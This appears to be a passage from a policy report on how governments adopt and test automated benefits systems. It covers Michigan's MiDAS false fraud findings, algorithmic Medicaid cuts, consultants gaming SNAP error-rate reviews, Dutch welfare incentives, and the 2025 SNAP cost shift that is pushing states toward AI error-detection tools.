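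1. MiDAS compared what a claimant had declared with what employers had reported. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and the system could spread that pay evenly over the weeks. This is Robodebt's mistake over a shorter period.
2. The system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. If the claimant did not return it, or chose certain answers, the system recorded fraud.
4. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of about four times their value, plus interest. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

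A claimant who had supposedly been overpaid $1,000 could therefore owe $5,000 before interest. The state later acknowledged that no human had checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

The agency reviewed about 22,000 of the automatic findings and concluded that 93% were not fraud. Some of those claimants may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, so the share of wrong debts may be lower. The distinction between fraud and mistake mattered a great deal to claimants because a fraud finding triggered the fourfold penalty.

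The penalties went into a state fund separate from the one that paid benefits. The penalty fund grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016, and lawmakers moved some of the money into the state's general budget. In most of this report's cases, public bodies saved money by not checking. Michigan also earned money from its false positives, at least until people challenged them, so it had even less reason to test MiDAS than an agency that pays for none of the harm.

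Grant Bauserman, who had claimed benefits for about six months, was told in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He appealed online straight away, but in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund anyway. In September it decided he had done nothing wrong, and it later returned his money. He and others sued, and the case took more than eight years.

Claimants had only six months to act after the state first took their money. The Legal News reports that the class therefore included only people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that people could claim damages from the state for breaches of their constitutional rights if no other adequate remedy existed. The dissenters objected that only the legislature should be able to create a right to such damages.

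The ruling led to a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024. Just over 3,000 people shared it, receiving about $6,500 each on average before any legal fees. But Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) puts the number affected at about 40,000. The agency had separately refunded about $21 million by 2017.

Michigan's taxpayers paid for the settlement. The legislature had set the money aside in September 2022, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Bauserman had sued only the agency, so none of the companies behind MiDAS had to contribute. Claimants sued three of those companies, SAS Institute, Fast Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, in a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2023). That case was still on appeal nearly eight years after the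 automatic findings stopped.

### Arkansas and Tennessee

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid should get. That year the state replaced their judgment with an algorithm that sorted people into tiers, saying it wanted more consistent decisions. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The state's staff could not explain results like hers.

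The state had skipped testing the program, and the lawsuit revealed that the software firm had made mistakes in how it treated diabetes and cerebral palsy. As a result, many people had received too few hours of care. In 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the algorithm because the state had not properly consulted the public before adopting it. The same order could have been made against an accurate algorithm, and it imposed no cost on the firm that had made the mistakes.

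Tennessee paid the consultancy Deloitte hundreds of millions of dollars to build a system that decides who qualifies for Medicaid. In August 2024 a federal judge, Waverly Crenshaw, ruled in *A.M.C. v. Smith* that the state had unlawfully ended people's cover. The system had placed some people in the wrong household and had not considered every way they might qualify. He wrote that people entitled to Medicaid should not need luck and determined lawyers to get it. The defendant was the head of the state's Medicaid programme, and Deloitte was not a party, so the legal duty to fix the problem fell on Tennessee. The judgment may still harm Deloitte's reputation, since it has built benefits systems for many states.

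Medicaid claimants in these cases sued the state, because the state owes them benefits and they usually have no contract with the vendor. The vendor then pays only if the state can recover money from it, which took a decade in Indiana.

### Paying a vendor a share of the savings

A newer contract gives vendors a more direct financial reason to refuse treatment requests. In January 2026, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, started a trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and planned to run it until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Medicare pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avoid.

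Suppose the share is 15% and a doctor requests a $10,000 treatment. The company earns $1,500 if it refuses the treatment and nothing if it approves it. Unless someone challenges the refusal and wins, the company earns the $1,500 whether or not the patient needed the treatment.

The trial has two safeguards that Robodebt and MiDAS lacked. A clinician must make any decision to refuse, and Medicare adjusts the payments based on quality measures. Whether the adjustment outweighs the $1,500 depends on how well those measures detect wrongful refusals that nobody appeals. No higher level of government is threatening Medicare with a penalty, so WISeR is evidence about contract design but not about whether cost shifts cause early adoption.

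### Which terms reward testing

| Contract or legal term | Example | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Speed targets | Indiana: up to $350,000 for a missed rollout milestone | Speed |
| Pay per saving | WISeR: a share of the spending avoided | Speed and refusals, unless errors reduce the fee |
| Indemnity | Indiana: IBM to pay half of federal penalties, but only after full rollout | Testing, if it applies from the first county |
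| Liability cap | Indiana: $125 million for direct damages, $3 million for indirect | Less testing, once likely losses exceed the cap |
| Trade secrecy | Vendors keep data and methods private | Speed, since few outsiders can check the system |
| Government immunity | Michigan before the 2022 ruling | Speed, since the state expects to pay little for harm |

Unlike the other contract terms, which affect who pays for an error, trade secrecy affects who can find it. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson 2023), a study of state AI contracts for the privacy group EPIC, reports that vendors routinely use trade secret law and contract clauses to withhold information that would help agencies or claimants correct mistakes. Agencies also buy AI through the same process as lifts and printers. An agency can check that a lift works by riding in it, but nobody in Arkansas could tell from the number alone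 whether someone's hours of care were right.

Immunity has weakened in Michigan. The state's highest court has also held that it is no defence against claims for breaches of constitutional rights, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*. The state now uses AI to look for errors in food assistance, and the risk of such claims gives officials a reason to test it that their predecessors lacked when they ordered MiDAS in 2011. That reason may still be weak, because a claimant has to show that the state violated the constitution, which is harder than showing that a computer made a mistake, and the six-month limit excluded most of the people MiDAS accused.

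Indiana's experience is a reason not to rely on vendor liability alone. IBM, a rich company, risked and eventually lost $125 million in direct damages, far more than most vendors of benefits software are likely to face. The project still failed, partly because IBM did not control the pace of the rollout. State officials approved each new group of counties and had publicly promised that the system would work.

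## Statistical studies of earlier penalties and fixed budgets

Economists have compared agencies under strong financial pressure with agencies under weak pressure. Most of these studies measure how many people receive benefits or how accurately agencies pay them, and very few look at software.

### Sanctions and shorter renewal periods in food stamps

From the early 1980s, an American state could lose federal money if its food stamp error rate was too high. By the late 1990s the limit was the national average, so some states would exceed it even if every state improved. Most sanctions were small. In 2001 California faced a sanction of $114 million, while the other 14 sanctioned states faced an average of about $1.4 million each. USDA usually negotiated, waiving part of the sanction and letting the state spend another part on better management.

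Working families made up 27% of food stamp cases in 2001 but accounted for 53% of overpaid dollars, probably because their pay changes from month to month. Many states responded by making these families renew their benefits at least every three months. Abt Associates' *Food Stamp Certification Periods and Payment Accuracy*, which covers 1997 to 2001, gives the national figures.

| Year | Working households that had to renew within 3 months | Payment error rate | Denials and terminations that were mistaken | States facing sanctions |
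|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 25.6% | 9.75% | 3.25% | not given |
| 1998 | 30.5% | 10.70% | 2.44% | 16 |
| 1999 | 32.9% | 9.86% | 2.61% | 16 |
| 2000 | 36.5% | 8.91% | 3.57% | 18 |
| 2001 | 33.1% | 8.66% | 5.49% | 15 |

Wrongful denials rose as payment errors fell from 1998 to 2001, as the multitask argument predicts. But payment errors fell partly because in 2000 USDA raised the smallest error it counted for eligible households from $5 to $25. Sanctions were also not the only incentive, since states could earn extra federal funding if their payment error rate was below 6% and their rate of wrongful denials was below the national average.

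Kabbani and Wilde (2003) used the government's quality control records for 1990 to 2000 to estimate the effect of the shorter periods. When the share of cases on short periods rose by 10 percentage points, the number of working households on food stamps fell by 2.6%, and the payment error rate fell by 0.8 points from an average of 13.1%. Kornfeld (2002) used data for 1987 to 1999 and found declines of 2.3% and 2.4% for two other types of household.

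Between 1997 and 2000, the share of working households on short periods rose by 10.9 percentage points. By Kabbani and Wilde's estimate, this would have removed about 65,000 working households, roughly a fifth of the total fall in their number. Most of the fall must have had other causes, such as the strong economy and the welfare reforms of 1996.

The main weakness of both studies is that states chose their own renewal periods. A state might shorten them just as more of its families were leaving the programme because their earnings rose, which would make shorter periods look more harmful than they were. The estimates also don't show how many of the missing households were still eligible. They measure the effects of shorter periods, not whether sanctions caused states to adopt them.

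Later work gives better evidence that the renewal process makes people drop out. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, compared SNAP households whose renewal interviews were scheduled early in the month with those scheduled later, who had less time to reschedule a missed interview. Households with later interviews were more than 20% less likely to renew. Those who failed to renew because of the later date lost $600 in benefits on average over the next year, and a quarter were still off the programme more than a year later. An interview date has little to do with a family's need, so this comparison is more convincing than one between states. But the study tested the timing of interviews, not their frequency, and involved no penalty.

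States could also have spent more on checking cases properly. The USDA Economic Research Service estimated from data for 1989 to 2005 that spending 10% more on certification, about $35 per household, would reduce an index of errors by 0.3 points from an average of 15.1. The effect was smaller between 1997 and 2002. The two error measures may differ, but the comparison suggests why a state might have preferred to make families renew more often.

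*Food Stamp Program* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how all 28 states it examined had tried to reduce payment errors. Their methods included extra training, supervisors' reviews of case files, matching claimants against other databases, and software to help caseworkers calculate benefits. Without a comparison group, the report can't show whether sanctioned states bought more software than the others.

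### States that changed the measurement

States largely measured their own payment error rates. Each state re-examined a random sample of its cases, and USDA checked some of them. A National Academy panel warned in 1987 that this gave state reviewers a conflict of interest, and recommended that the federal government do the reviews instead.

Congress redesigned the penalties in 2002. From 2004 to 2015 USDA awarded states more than $220 million in bonuses for accuracy and imposed almost $27 million in penalties. In September 2015 its inspector general, USDA OIG, published an audit of eight states. Private consultants had taught state reviewers to treat each error as something to reduce or remove:

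1. A reviewer who found an error asked for more payslips than usual, hoping that a longer average would shrink it. In one case this reduced the error from $91 to $74.
2. The reviewer looked for expenses that the family had never reported, such as prescriptions, to offset the error. USDA's rules forbade this.
3. A committee, sometimes including the consultant, went over the remaining errors. It reduced one from $164 to $84, partly by averaging child support over a longer period.
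4. If the rules gave a reason to drop the case from the sample, the state could drop it.

Reviewers did not check cases that seemed correct as closely, so the extra work could only lower the error rate. According to USDA OIG, Wisconsin also left verifying information out of documents it gave to USDA.

| State | Year it hired a consultant | Error rate the year before | Error rate the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
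| Connecticut | 2004 | 8.77% | 4.94% |
| Nebraska | 2005 | 5.60% | 4.45% |
| Florida | 2007 | 8.59% | 4.15% |
| Wisconsin | 2009 | 7.38% | 1.11% |
| Texas | 2010 | 6.90% | 2.13% |
| Maryland | 2012 | 6.06% | 3.40% |
| Vermont | 2014 | 9.66% | 2.58% |

The average fall was 55%, or 52% after allowing for the national trend. The auditors attributed the fall mainly to the consultants. The USDA agency that runs SNAP objected that the auditors had not examined other causes and had reviewed fewer than 2% of the cases. The auditors replied that they had chosen the cases at random and had found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained such sudden drops.

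The 55% probably overstates the consultants' effect, because a state is most likely to hire one after an unusually bad year, when its error rate would tend to fall anyway. The effect in the more direct evidence is smaller but still substantial. In what appears to be a single state, reviewers cut the reported error rate from 3.86% to 3.45%, and the committee then cut it to 2.91%, a total reduction of about a quarter.

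Officials in two states told the auditors they had hired a consultant to keep up with other states. One state's SNAP director blamed competition for bonus money, and four of the seven states in the table received more than $15 million in bonuses soon after hiring. Staff in three states had objected to the consultants' methods. Rewards as well as penalties can therefore distort a measure when the people who stand to gain also do the measuring.

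The audit led to a federal investigation. The Justice Department alleged that states had submitted false data after working with one firm, Julie Osnes Consulting. Texas agreed to pay $15.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Health and Human Services Commission Agrees to Pay Over $15 Million*. Virginia and Wisconsin paid about $7 million each, and Osnes and her firm paid $751,571. The law firm Constantine Cannon (2021) counted nine settlements, totaling more than $67 million, by the time Tennessee agreed to pay in August 2021.

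USDA's own review found data problems in 42 of the 53 state and territorial agencies. The department at first expected to assign rates to states with biased reviews, according to its planning memo, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Fiscal Year 2015 Quality Control Error Rate*. It then decided it could not validate the 42 agencies' figures and published rates for only the other 11, according to the Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*. There was no national rate for 2015 or 2016. USDA also withheld $31 million in bonuses for 2013 and 2014 while the Justice Department investigated, Agri-Pulse reported.

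The episode makes the national record of 3.2% in 2013 hard to trust, along with any study that relies on error rates from those years. The adoption inequality also left out the option of hiring someone to change the measurement. This was quick and likely to avoid the penalty, so a state that wanted a lower error rate did not necessarily need better software. Similarly, if a state judges a new AI tool by an error rate that its own staff calculate, the rate might fall because of the reviewers and not the tool.

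### Fixed welfare budgets in Dutch municipalities

Dutch municipalities pay welfare to residents who have no other adequate income. Until 2001 the national government refunded 90% of what they spent. Since 2004 most municipalities have received a fixed budget, so they keep any surplus and cover any deficit themselves. They can't change who qualifies or how much people receive, so they can save money only by having fewer people on welfare.

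Kok, Tempelman and colleagues (2017), in *Do Incentives for Municipalities Reduce the Welfare Caseload?*, used the fact that the new system gave large municipalities a much stronger incentive than small ones. The government based large municipalities' budgets on characteristics they could not easily influence, such as the share of single parents, and small municipalities' budgets on their own spending three years earlier.

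Suppose a municipality saves €12,000 by keeping someone off welfare for a year. A large city keeps the money, but a small town's budget falls by about the same amount three years later, so the town gains almost nothing. For municipalities of more than 60,000 people, the share of the budget that did not depend on past spending rose from 12.5% in 2002 to 40% in 2004 and 100% in 2006. For those under 25,000, it stayed at zero until at least 2008.

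Kok and colleagues used administrative records to track whether almost 900,000 people were on welfare in each quarter from 1999 to 2008. They compared changes in large and small municipalities, adjusting for age, family situation, local unemployment and other differences. By 2008 the stronger incentive had reduced the number of people on welfare by 14%, or about 43,000 people, which was 39% of the total decline since 2000. The number on welfare for at least two years in a row fell by 12%, so municipalities did not simply pick the people who were easiest to move off welfare.

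The main doubt is whether small municipalities are a good comparison. In 2000, 5.8% of working-age people in large municipalities were on welfare, but only 1.4% in small ones. Large municipalities may have benefited more from the economic recovery than the regional unemployment rate shows. Kok and colleagues respond that welfare use moved in parallel in both groups until 2002, and that they also used the gradual strengthening of the incentive within the larger municipalities. The small municipalities also had fixed budgets from 2004, so the 14% is the estimated effect of a strong incentive compared with a weak one.

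The study also doesn't show what happened to people who left welfare or never started receiving it, and Kok and colleagues acknowledge that not all of them found jobs. Municipalities could help people into work or discourage them from applying. Some told applicants to look for work for four weeks before coming back, and in an experiment by Bolhaar and others (2016), some applicants told to do this never came back. Municipalities also tightened enforcement after the reform. Rotterdam, one of the large cities with the strong incentive, later used an algorithm to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, but the study ends in 2008 and did not measure software use.

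American estimates of the effect of fixed budgets are less precise. In 1996 the federal government replaced a matching grant for cash welfare with a fixed sum, and economists estimated that the whole reform cut the caseload by about 20%. The reform also introduced time limits, which account for 6 or 7 percentage points of that fall, so Kok and colleagues conclude that the change in funding cut the caseload by at most 14%. Baicker (2005) estimated a 40% fall in spending from such a change, but states could reduce spending by paying each family less as well as by cutting the caseload.

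Paying contractors by results has had more uneven effects. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied Dutch firms that earned a fee for each person they placed in work. For people who were ready to work, strong payment by results raised the placement rate by three percentage points. For people with impairments it brought no overall improvement, and firms concentrated on the easiest clients. A flat fee gives a firm no extra reward for a difficult case, whereas a municipality saves more by helping someone who would otherwise need welfare for years.

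### An early comparison under the 2025 law

The SNAP cost shift allows a similar comparison. *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth 2026) divides the states by their 2024 error rates. The 33 states with rates between 6% and 13.33% had the most to gain from improving quickly. The 8 states below 6% had less to gain, and the 10 jurisdictions above 13.33% could postpone payments by keeping their rates high.

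If pressure to cut errors made states drop households, the 33 states should have lost the most. Their caseloads fell by an average of 10.3% from June 2025 to April 2026, compared with 7.0% in states with error rates below 6% and 7.2% in those above 13.33%. Without Arizona, where the caseload halved, the average for the 33 states was 9.0%. Corinth found no statistically significant difference between the groups, and when larger states were given more weight, the states with the weakest incentive to cut errors had the steepest decline.

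This is weaker evidence against an effect than it may seem. If the law frightened all states equally, they would all have cut back and the comparison would show no difference. The baseline group had only eight states, so the method could easily miss a difference of two or three points. Corinth presents the result as descriptive and does not claim that the cost shift had no effect. The caseload is also an indirect measure of pressure to adopt AI, since a state could buy software without changing its caseload.

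Corinth also qualifies the argument that the payment error rate rewards wrongful denials. Approving a household lowers a state's error rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 applicants with confusing wage records were not entitled to anything, so approving them all would produce an error rate of 20% among them. A state with a rate of 10% would have a lower rate if it refused them. If only 5 of the 100 were not entitled, approving them all would lower the state's rate. So the formula favours refusal only in the more doubtful cases, which often involve people with irregular work.

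A small overpayment, up to the $58 that the rules ignore, gives a state a slightly lower error rate than paying the exact amount, because it increases total benefits without counting as an error. Deliberate overpayment is illegal, but a developer who trained software only to minimise the error rate could accidentally encourage overpayment.

### Studies of technology itself

The evidence from food stamps and Dutch welfare shows that agencies respond to financial pressure, often by making it harder for people to get or keep benefits. It doesn't show that they respond by buying AI. Studies that measure technology adoption provide some evidence that financial pressure has the opposite effect.

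*The Adoption of Robotics by Government Agencies* (Whitford, Yates and colleagues, 2019) uses two national censuses of American crime laboratories to study which ones adopted robots, for example to process DNA samples. Adoption depended on a laboratory's budget, the demands on it and how professional its staff were. Whitford and colleagues concluded that agencies can adopt early if they have both the capacity and the need. This contradicts the simple claim that the agencies shortest of money adopt first, but a growing workload may still push agencies to adopt.

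Unlike a benefits office, a crime laboratory can test a robot on samples whose correct result it already knows. Larger budgets may also partly reflect larger laboratories, which have more use for a robot. Whitford and colleagues did not study penalties, so their results can't show whether a penalty would make a poorer agency adopt sooner. They also mention a case that fits the idea that need leads agencies to adopt. The US tax agency, which had lost about a third of its staff, spent about $190,000 on software to check vendors' compliance and freed thousands of staff hours.

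*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, found that departments commonly justified the systems by citing staff shortages, procedural burdens and heavy workloads. This is weak evidence of a link between strain and adoption, because only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear on the register and the study doesn't compare their workloads or budgets with those of the others. An overworked department that decided against AI would not be on the register. Departments also have reason to present a purchase as a response to shortages even if something else prompted it.

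The 2025 law could provide a more direct test. Researchers could use Corinth's three groups of states but compare when states bought AI and whether they tested it first, rather than how many people were on SNAP. If the cost shift is driving early adoption, the 33 states with the most to gain should have bought sooner and tested less.

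## US food assistance since 2025: a cost shift observed as it happens

Researchers comparing states under strong and weak pressure need to know how much each state could owe and when it bought its software. For SNAP, both facts are becoming public while states are still deciding what to do. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed on 4 July 2025, states will start paying a share in October 2027. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Quality Control* (2026) gives the schedule.

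| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

A state pays its share on all the benefits it issues, not only on the errors. A state that issues $1 billion in benefits a year owes nothing at an error rate of 5.99% but $50 million at 6%, although the two rates differ by only $100,000 in errors.

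Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, estimate that 35 states and Guam would together owe roughly $9 billion in the first year. They work for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the cost shift, but their estimates are simple arithmetic on USDA's error rates and benefit totals. The amounts could change a lot because SNAP enrollment is falling quickly.

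The law also cut the federal share of the cost of running SNAP from 50% to 25% in October 2026. States now pay three quarters of a caseworker's salary instead of half, a 50% increase. USDA told states in *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Provisions of the Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026) that it could not waive the cut, which applied even to computer projects it had already approved. Some of this cost has moved down to counties. According to Bergh and Rosenbaum, Ohio will cover only $12.5 million of the roughly $38 million that its counties will lose next year, and North Carolina's counties face about $52 million in extra costs.

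### Which year's errors count

A state's bill depends on errors it made two or three years earlier.

| Payments due | Errors that count | USDA finalises the rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 to September 2028 | October 2024 to September 2025, or the following year if the state prefers | June 2026 or June 2027 |
| October 2028 to September 2029 | October 2025 to September 2026 | June 2027 |
| October 2029 to September 2030 | October 2026 to September 2027 | June 2028 |

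Three quarters of fiscal year 2025 had passed when the law took effect, so states could do almost nothing about that year's rate. Their only real chance to reduce the first two bills was fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. Few improvements work that fast, because new eligibility workers often need a year or more of training, and states have to buy, develop and pilot new software.

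Software that a state starts using now can't affect what the state owes before October 2029. West Virginia, for example, expects its AI tool to be fully running by early 2027. States buying now therefore can't lower their first two bills by skipping a test, although the year that determines the third has already begun.

States also get little feedback on whether a measure works. The official review of errors takes up to two years, according to *Common Missteps on the Road to Lower SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026), a guide from Code for America, a non-profit that helps governments with technology. A legislature may therefore learn that its plan failed only after paying for it. The guide also warns that some of the measures before state legislatures would probably raise error rates.

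SNAP rules include a hold-harmless period, which lasts until 120 days after a change in the law takes effect. But USDA counted the 120 days from the day Trump signed the Act, and it did not finish issuing even preliminary guidance until 31 October 2025, the day before the period ended. States spent the period waiting for instructions, when it should have given them time to test new methods. Before USDA clarified the rules in December, some states that relied on the incomplete October guidance cut off immigrants who were still entitled to benefits.

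### Why New Jersey may pay for improving

Senators added an exception that delays payments for the states with the highest error rates. According to Ballotpedia, a state qualifies if its rate multiplied by 1.5 reaches 20%, which takes a rate of about 13.33%. A state that qualifies with its fiscal 2025 rate pays nothing until fiscal 2029, and one that qualifies with its fiscal 2026 rate pays nothing until fiscal 2030. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) lists the places that have qualified so far: Alaska, Delaware, Georgia, Illinois, New Mexico, Oregon and the District of Columbia. Alaska's rate was 23.15%.

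New Jersey had a rate of 14.33% in fiscal 2024 and would have qualified if it had stayed there. Instead it cut the rate to 6.86%, the largest improvement of any state. It may now owe 5% of its benefits, or roughly $100 million, in the first year.

Bergh and Rosenbaum call this a punishment for improving, and in the short run they are right. If New Jersey's rate stays at 6.86% and its benefits don't change, it will have paid $300 million by September 2030. If its rate had stayed at 14.33%, it would have paid nothing for two years and then 15% of benefits, also $300 million in total. After that, the lower rate saves the state $200 million a year, but those savings start only after the next governor's election.

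New York missed the exception by even less. Its rate of 13.18% was 0.15 points too low, and the state may owe $1.15 billion in the first year. Michigan's rate of 9.89% was 0.11 points below the 10% threshold, which saved the state about $150 million.

### A deal to postpone the payments

On 6 December 2026 the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees released a farm bill that would postpone every state's payments to fiscal year 2030. A Senate committee had voted down an earlier version in August (Roll Call, *Farm bill rejected in partisan split over food stamp cost-sharing*, 2026). Higham reported that Republicans had offered a one-year delay and, after the November midterm elections, agreed to two.

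Congress had not passed the deal by 8 December, and its prospects were poor. Cameron's *Farm bill complicates efforts to avert government shutdown* (2026) reported that there was still no other bill to attach it to. Senate leaders wanted to put it into a large year-end package, but House leaders preferred a separate funding bill, according to Rosenberg's *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (2026). CBS News' *House unveils short-term funding bill to avoid shutdown* (2026) reported that the House published a short-term measure on 8 December that was narrower than the Senate's plan. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, opposed the delay because it would keep federal taxpayers covering states' mistakes.

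Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, told reporters that the deal gives states two years to reduce their error rates, according to Times Republican's *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance* (2026). That may overstate how much time they have. Under the present rules, states' payments in fiscal 2030 depend on errors made between October 2026 and September 2027. Unless the bill changes this, states would avoid two annual payments but would have no more time to prepare for the one in fiscal 2030.

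### What five places have bought or planned

| Place | What the software does | Price | Reported result | Possible bill in fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Looks for errors before the state approves a case | The ACLU has requested the contract | $150,000 in potential errors in three months | $300m |
| Nevada | Scores cases each month by the likelihood and size of an error | About $1m | $130,000 in monthly overpayments | $50m |
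| West Virginia | Same product as Nevada | Nearly $900,000 | Not yet fully running | $30m |
| Florida | Would review eligibility decisions with machine learning | $4m in the budget | None yet | $900m |
| New York City | Flags figures that don't match before a caseworker submits a case | $9m consultancy contract | About 70 staff are testing it | $1,150m for the whole state |

Michigan's tool, MiCARA, runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications. David Knezek, the state health department's chief operating officer, told senators in March 2026 that it would let the department check every case before paying, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). He also described it as a way to find the cases "most likely for fraud", although most payment errors are honest mistakes.

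According to Blake, Nevada has reported that its SAS tool has not led to any wrongful denials or delays. Nevada has provided more information than Michigan, but its statement doesn't show how many correct cases were sent to caseworkers unnecessarily because of their scores.

Florida's plan is the vaguest. The legislature added five sentences to the state budget that tell the welfare agency to hire a vendor and get the error rate below 6%. Garcia, in *Florida may hire an AI vendor*, notes that they don't settle whether the AI would only flag cases or could also decide them. The agency had asked for nearly $50 million to modernise the ageing computer system it uses to process applications, but legislative leaders removed that money from the same budget. They funded the AI purchase, which cost a twelfth as much and promised a result sooner. In August, seven Democratic members of Congress from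 Florida questioned the plan, agreeing that the state had to act urgently but calling AI a "relatively unproven" way to find errors (WLRN, *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI*, 2026).

New York City's welfare department developed its AI tool with the consultancy McKinsey on Amazon's cloud service, and about 70 staff are testing it for unintended consequences before the city extends it to others, according to Stratman, in *NYC using AI to help administer SNAP food-assistance benefits*. Mayor Zohran Mamdani cancelled the McKinsey contract to save money, and the department is taking over the work itself. The city's case shows that an agency facing a tight budget and a state-wide penalty can still run a trial.

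Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers make the final decisions. That protects claimants only if caseworkers have the time and confidence to overrule the software. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit claimants, told States Newsroom that reviewers need to understand the limits of an AI system or they will defer to it too much. Even when the caseworker eventually gets the case right, a flag can do harm, because a family may wait weeks for a review in an office with a backlog. Such delays do not count towards the payment error rate.

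### What the tools would have to achieve

The adoption inequality easily explains Nevada's decision to buy. If the tool costs $1 million and the bill is $50 million, the purchase breaks even at a 2% chance of avoiding the bill. West Virginia breaks even at 3%. Florida's $4 million would break even at 0.4% if the tool could get the state's error rate below 6%, which would mean halving it. If the tool could only get the rate below 10%, it would save the state about $300 million and break even at 1.3%.

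At these odds, a state can sensibly buy a tool that it expects to fail. The decision would change only if the expected harm to claimants were large and the state had to pay for much of it. If Nevada gives its tool a 10% chance of success, for example, buying it is worthwhile unless the state's own share of the harm exceeds $4 million.

The reported results fall short of what the states need. Nevada's $50 million bill is 5% of its benefits, so the state issues about $1 billion a year, or $83 million a month. The $130,000 in errors that caseworkers found is 0.16% of a month's benefits. Nevada's error rate was 6.22% and has to fall by slightly more than 0.22 points, so the errors found so far would cover about 70% of the gap if all of them were real and would have counted toward the rate.

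That could be too pessimistic. The $130,000 appears to be the monthly value of the errors that caseworkers found during the first two months. If they correct those cases, the savings continue until each household's circumstances change, and correcting newly found errors adds to them. At that pace Nevada would close the gap in about three months. But a risk score puts the worst cases first, so later months will probably add less. Kelly Cantrelle, a senior Nevada official, told SAS she hopes that the tool and a separate income-checking system will together cut the error rate by up to two points, about 13 times as much as the reported finds.

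Michigan has further to go, because it has to cut its error rate by 1.89 percentage points to reach the next threshold down. Its possible bill of $300 million is 10% of its annual benefits, so those benefits total $3 billion a year, or $750 million every three months. The $150,000 in potential errors is 0.02% of the three-month total.

Knezek's description of the result leaves unclear how many cases the $150,000 came from. The state reviewed 17,500 cases in three months, but Michigan Public reported that the money came from about 1,500 of them. If the remaining 16,000 contained errors at the same rate, the total would be $1.75 million, or 0.23% of benefits. That would still be far short, although corrections that last several months would add to it.

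Michigan pays about $180 a month per person on SNAP. At an error rate of 9.89%, 17,500 cases would contain roughly $310,000 in errors even if every recipient lived alone, and more with larger households. If the tool found only $150,000 in all 17,500 cases, it missed at least half of the total. If it found $150,000 in just 1,500 cases, it found roughly three times what typical two-person households would contain. In that case, either the tool was very good at choosing cases with errors or some of its "potential" errors were not errors. Without a count of the false positives, nobody outside the department can tell which.

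Catching some real errors won't lower either state's official error rate, because the rate leaves out errors of $58 or less. The errors Michigan found averaged about $100 on the narrower reading, so some of them may well have been too small to count. According to Better Government Lab, Congress has considered removing this threshold. More of the errors the tools catch would then count, but every state's rate would rise.

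### Luck and the error rate

Each state's rate is an estimate from a sample of cases, so it can change by chance even when the state's accuracy doesn't. Brookings' *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* found that the 95% confidence intervals around states' rates are wider than most of the penalty brackets. The 5% and 10% brackets are each two points wide, and an interval wider than that means a standard error (a measure of sampling noise) of more than half a point. Nevada's gap of 0.22 points is less than half of one standard error.

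If the standard error is half a point and Nevada's true rate is 6.22%, the state would have a 33% chance of measuring below 6% without doing anything. If the tool cuts the true rate by 0.16 points, that chance rises to 45%. The extra 12 percentage points are worth about $6 million a year to the state, six times the price of the tool, even though the true rate would still be above 6%.

Sampling noise therefore makes a weak tool worth buying for a state near a threshold, but it also makes the tool very hard to judge. If Nevada's rate comes in at 5.8%, officials will probably credit the software, though the state could easily have had the same result without it. Michigan can't count on luck in the same way, because the 1.89 points it needs are almost four standard errors on the same assumption. The effect it has reported is about a twenty-fifth of one standard error.

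### Federal approval and the caseworker's role

In February 2025, more than four months before the cost shift became law, USDA set conditions for AI in SNAP. Its *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) tells states to notify the department when they introduce simpler automation, such as chatbots and bots that follow fixed rules. For AI, including software that flags cases for extra review, states need approval before they start. Michigan's and Nevada's tools both appear to fit that description.

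A state that wants approval must explain how the technology will affect access to benefits, staff duties, security and privacy. It must also describe how it will audit individual decisions when someone appeals, and how it will monitor accuracy. These conditions cover explanation and appeals, two of the three tests for an immature system, fairly well. They are weaker on the third, the error rate, because a state can promise to monitor accuracy after launch without measuring it first. The document is also guidance, which doesn't have the force of law by itself.

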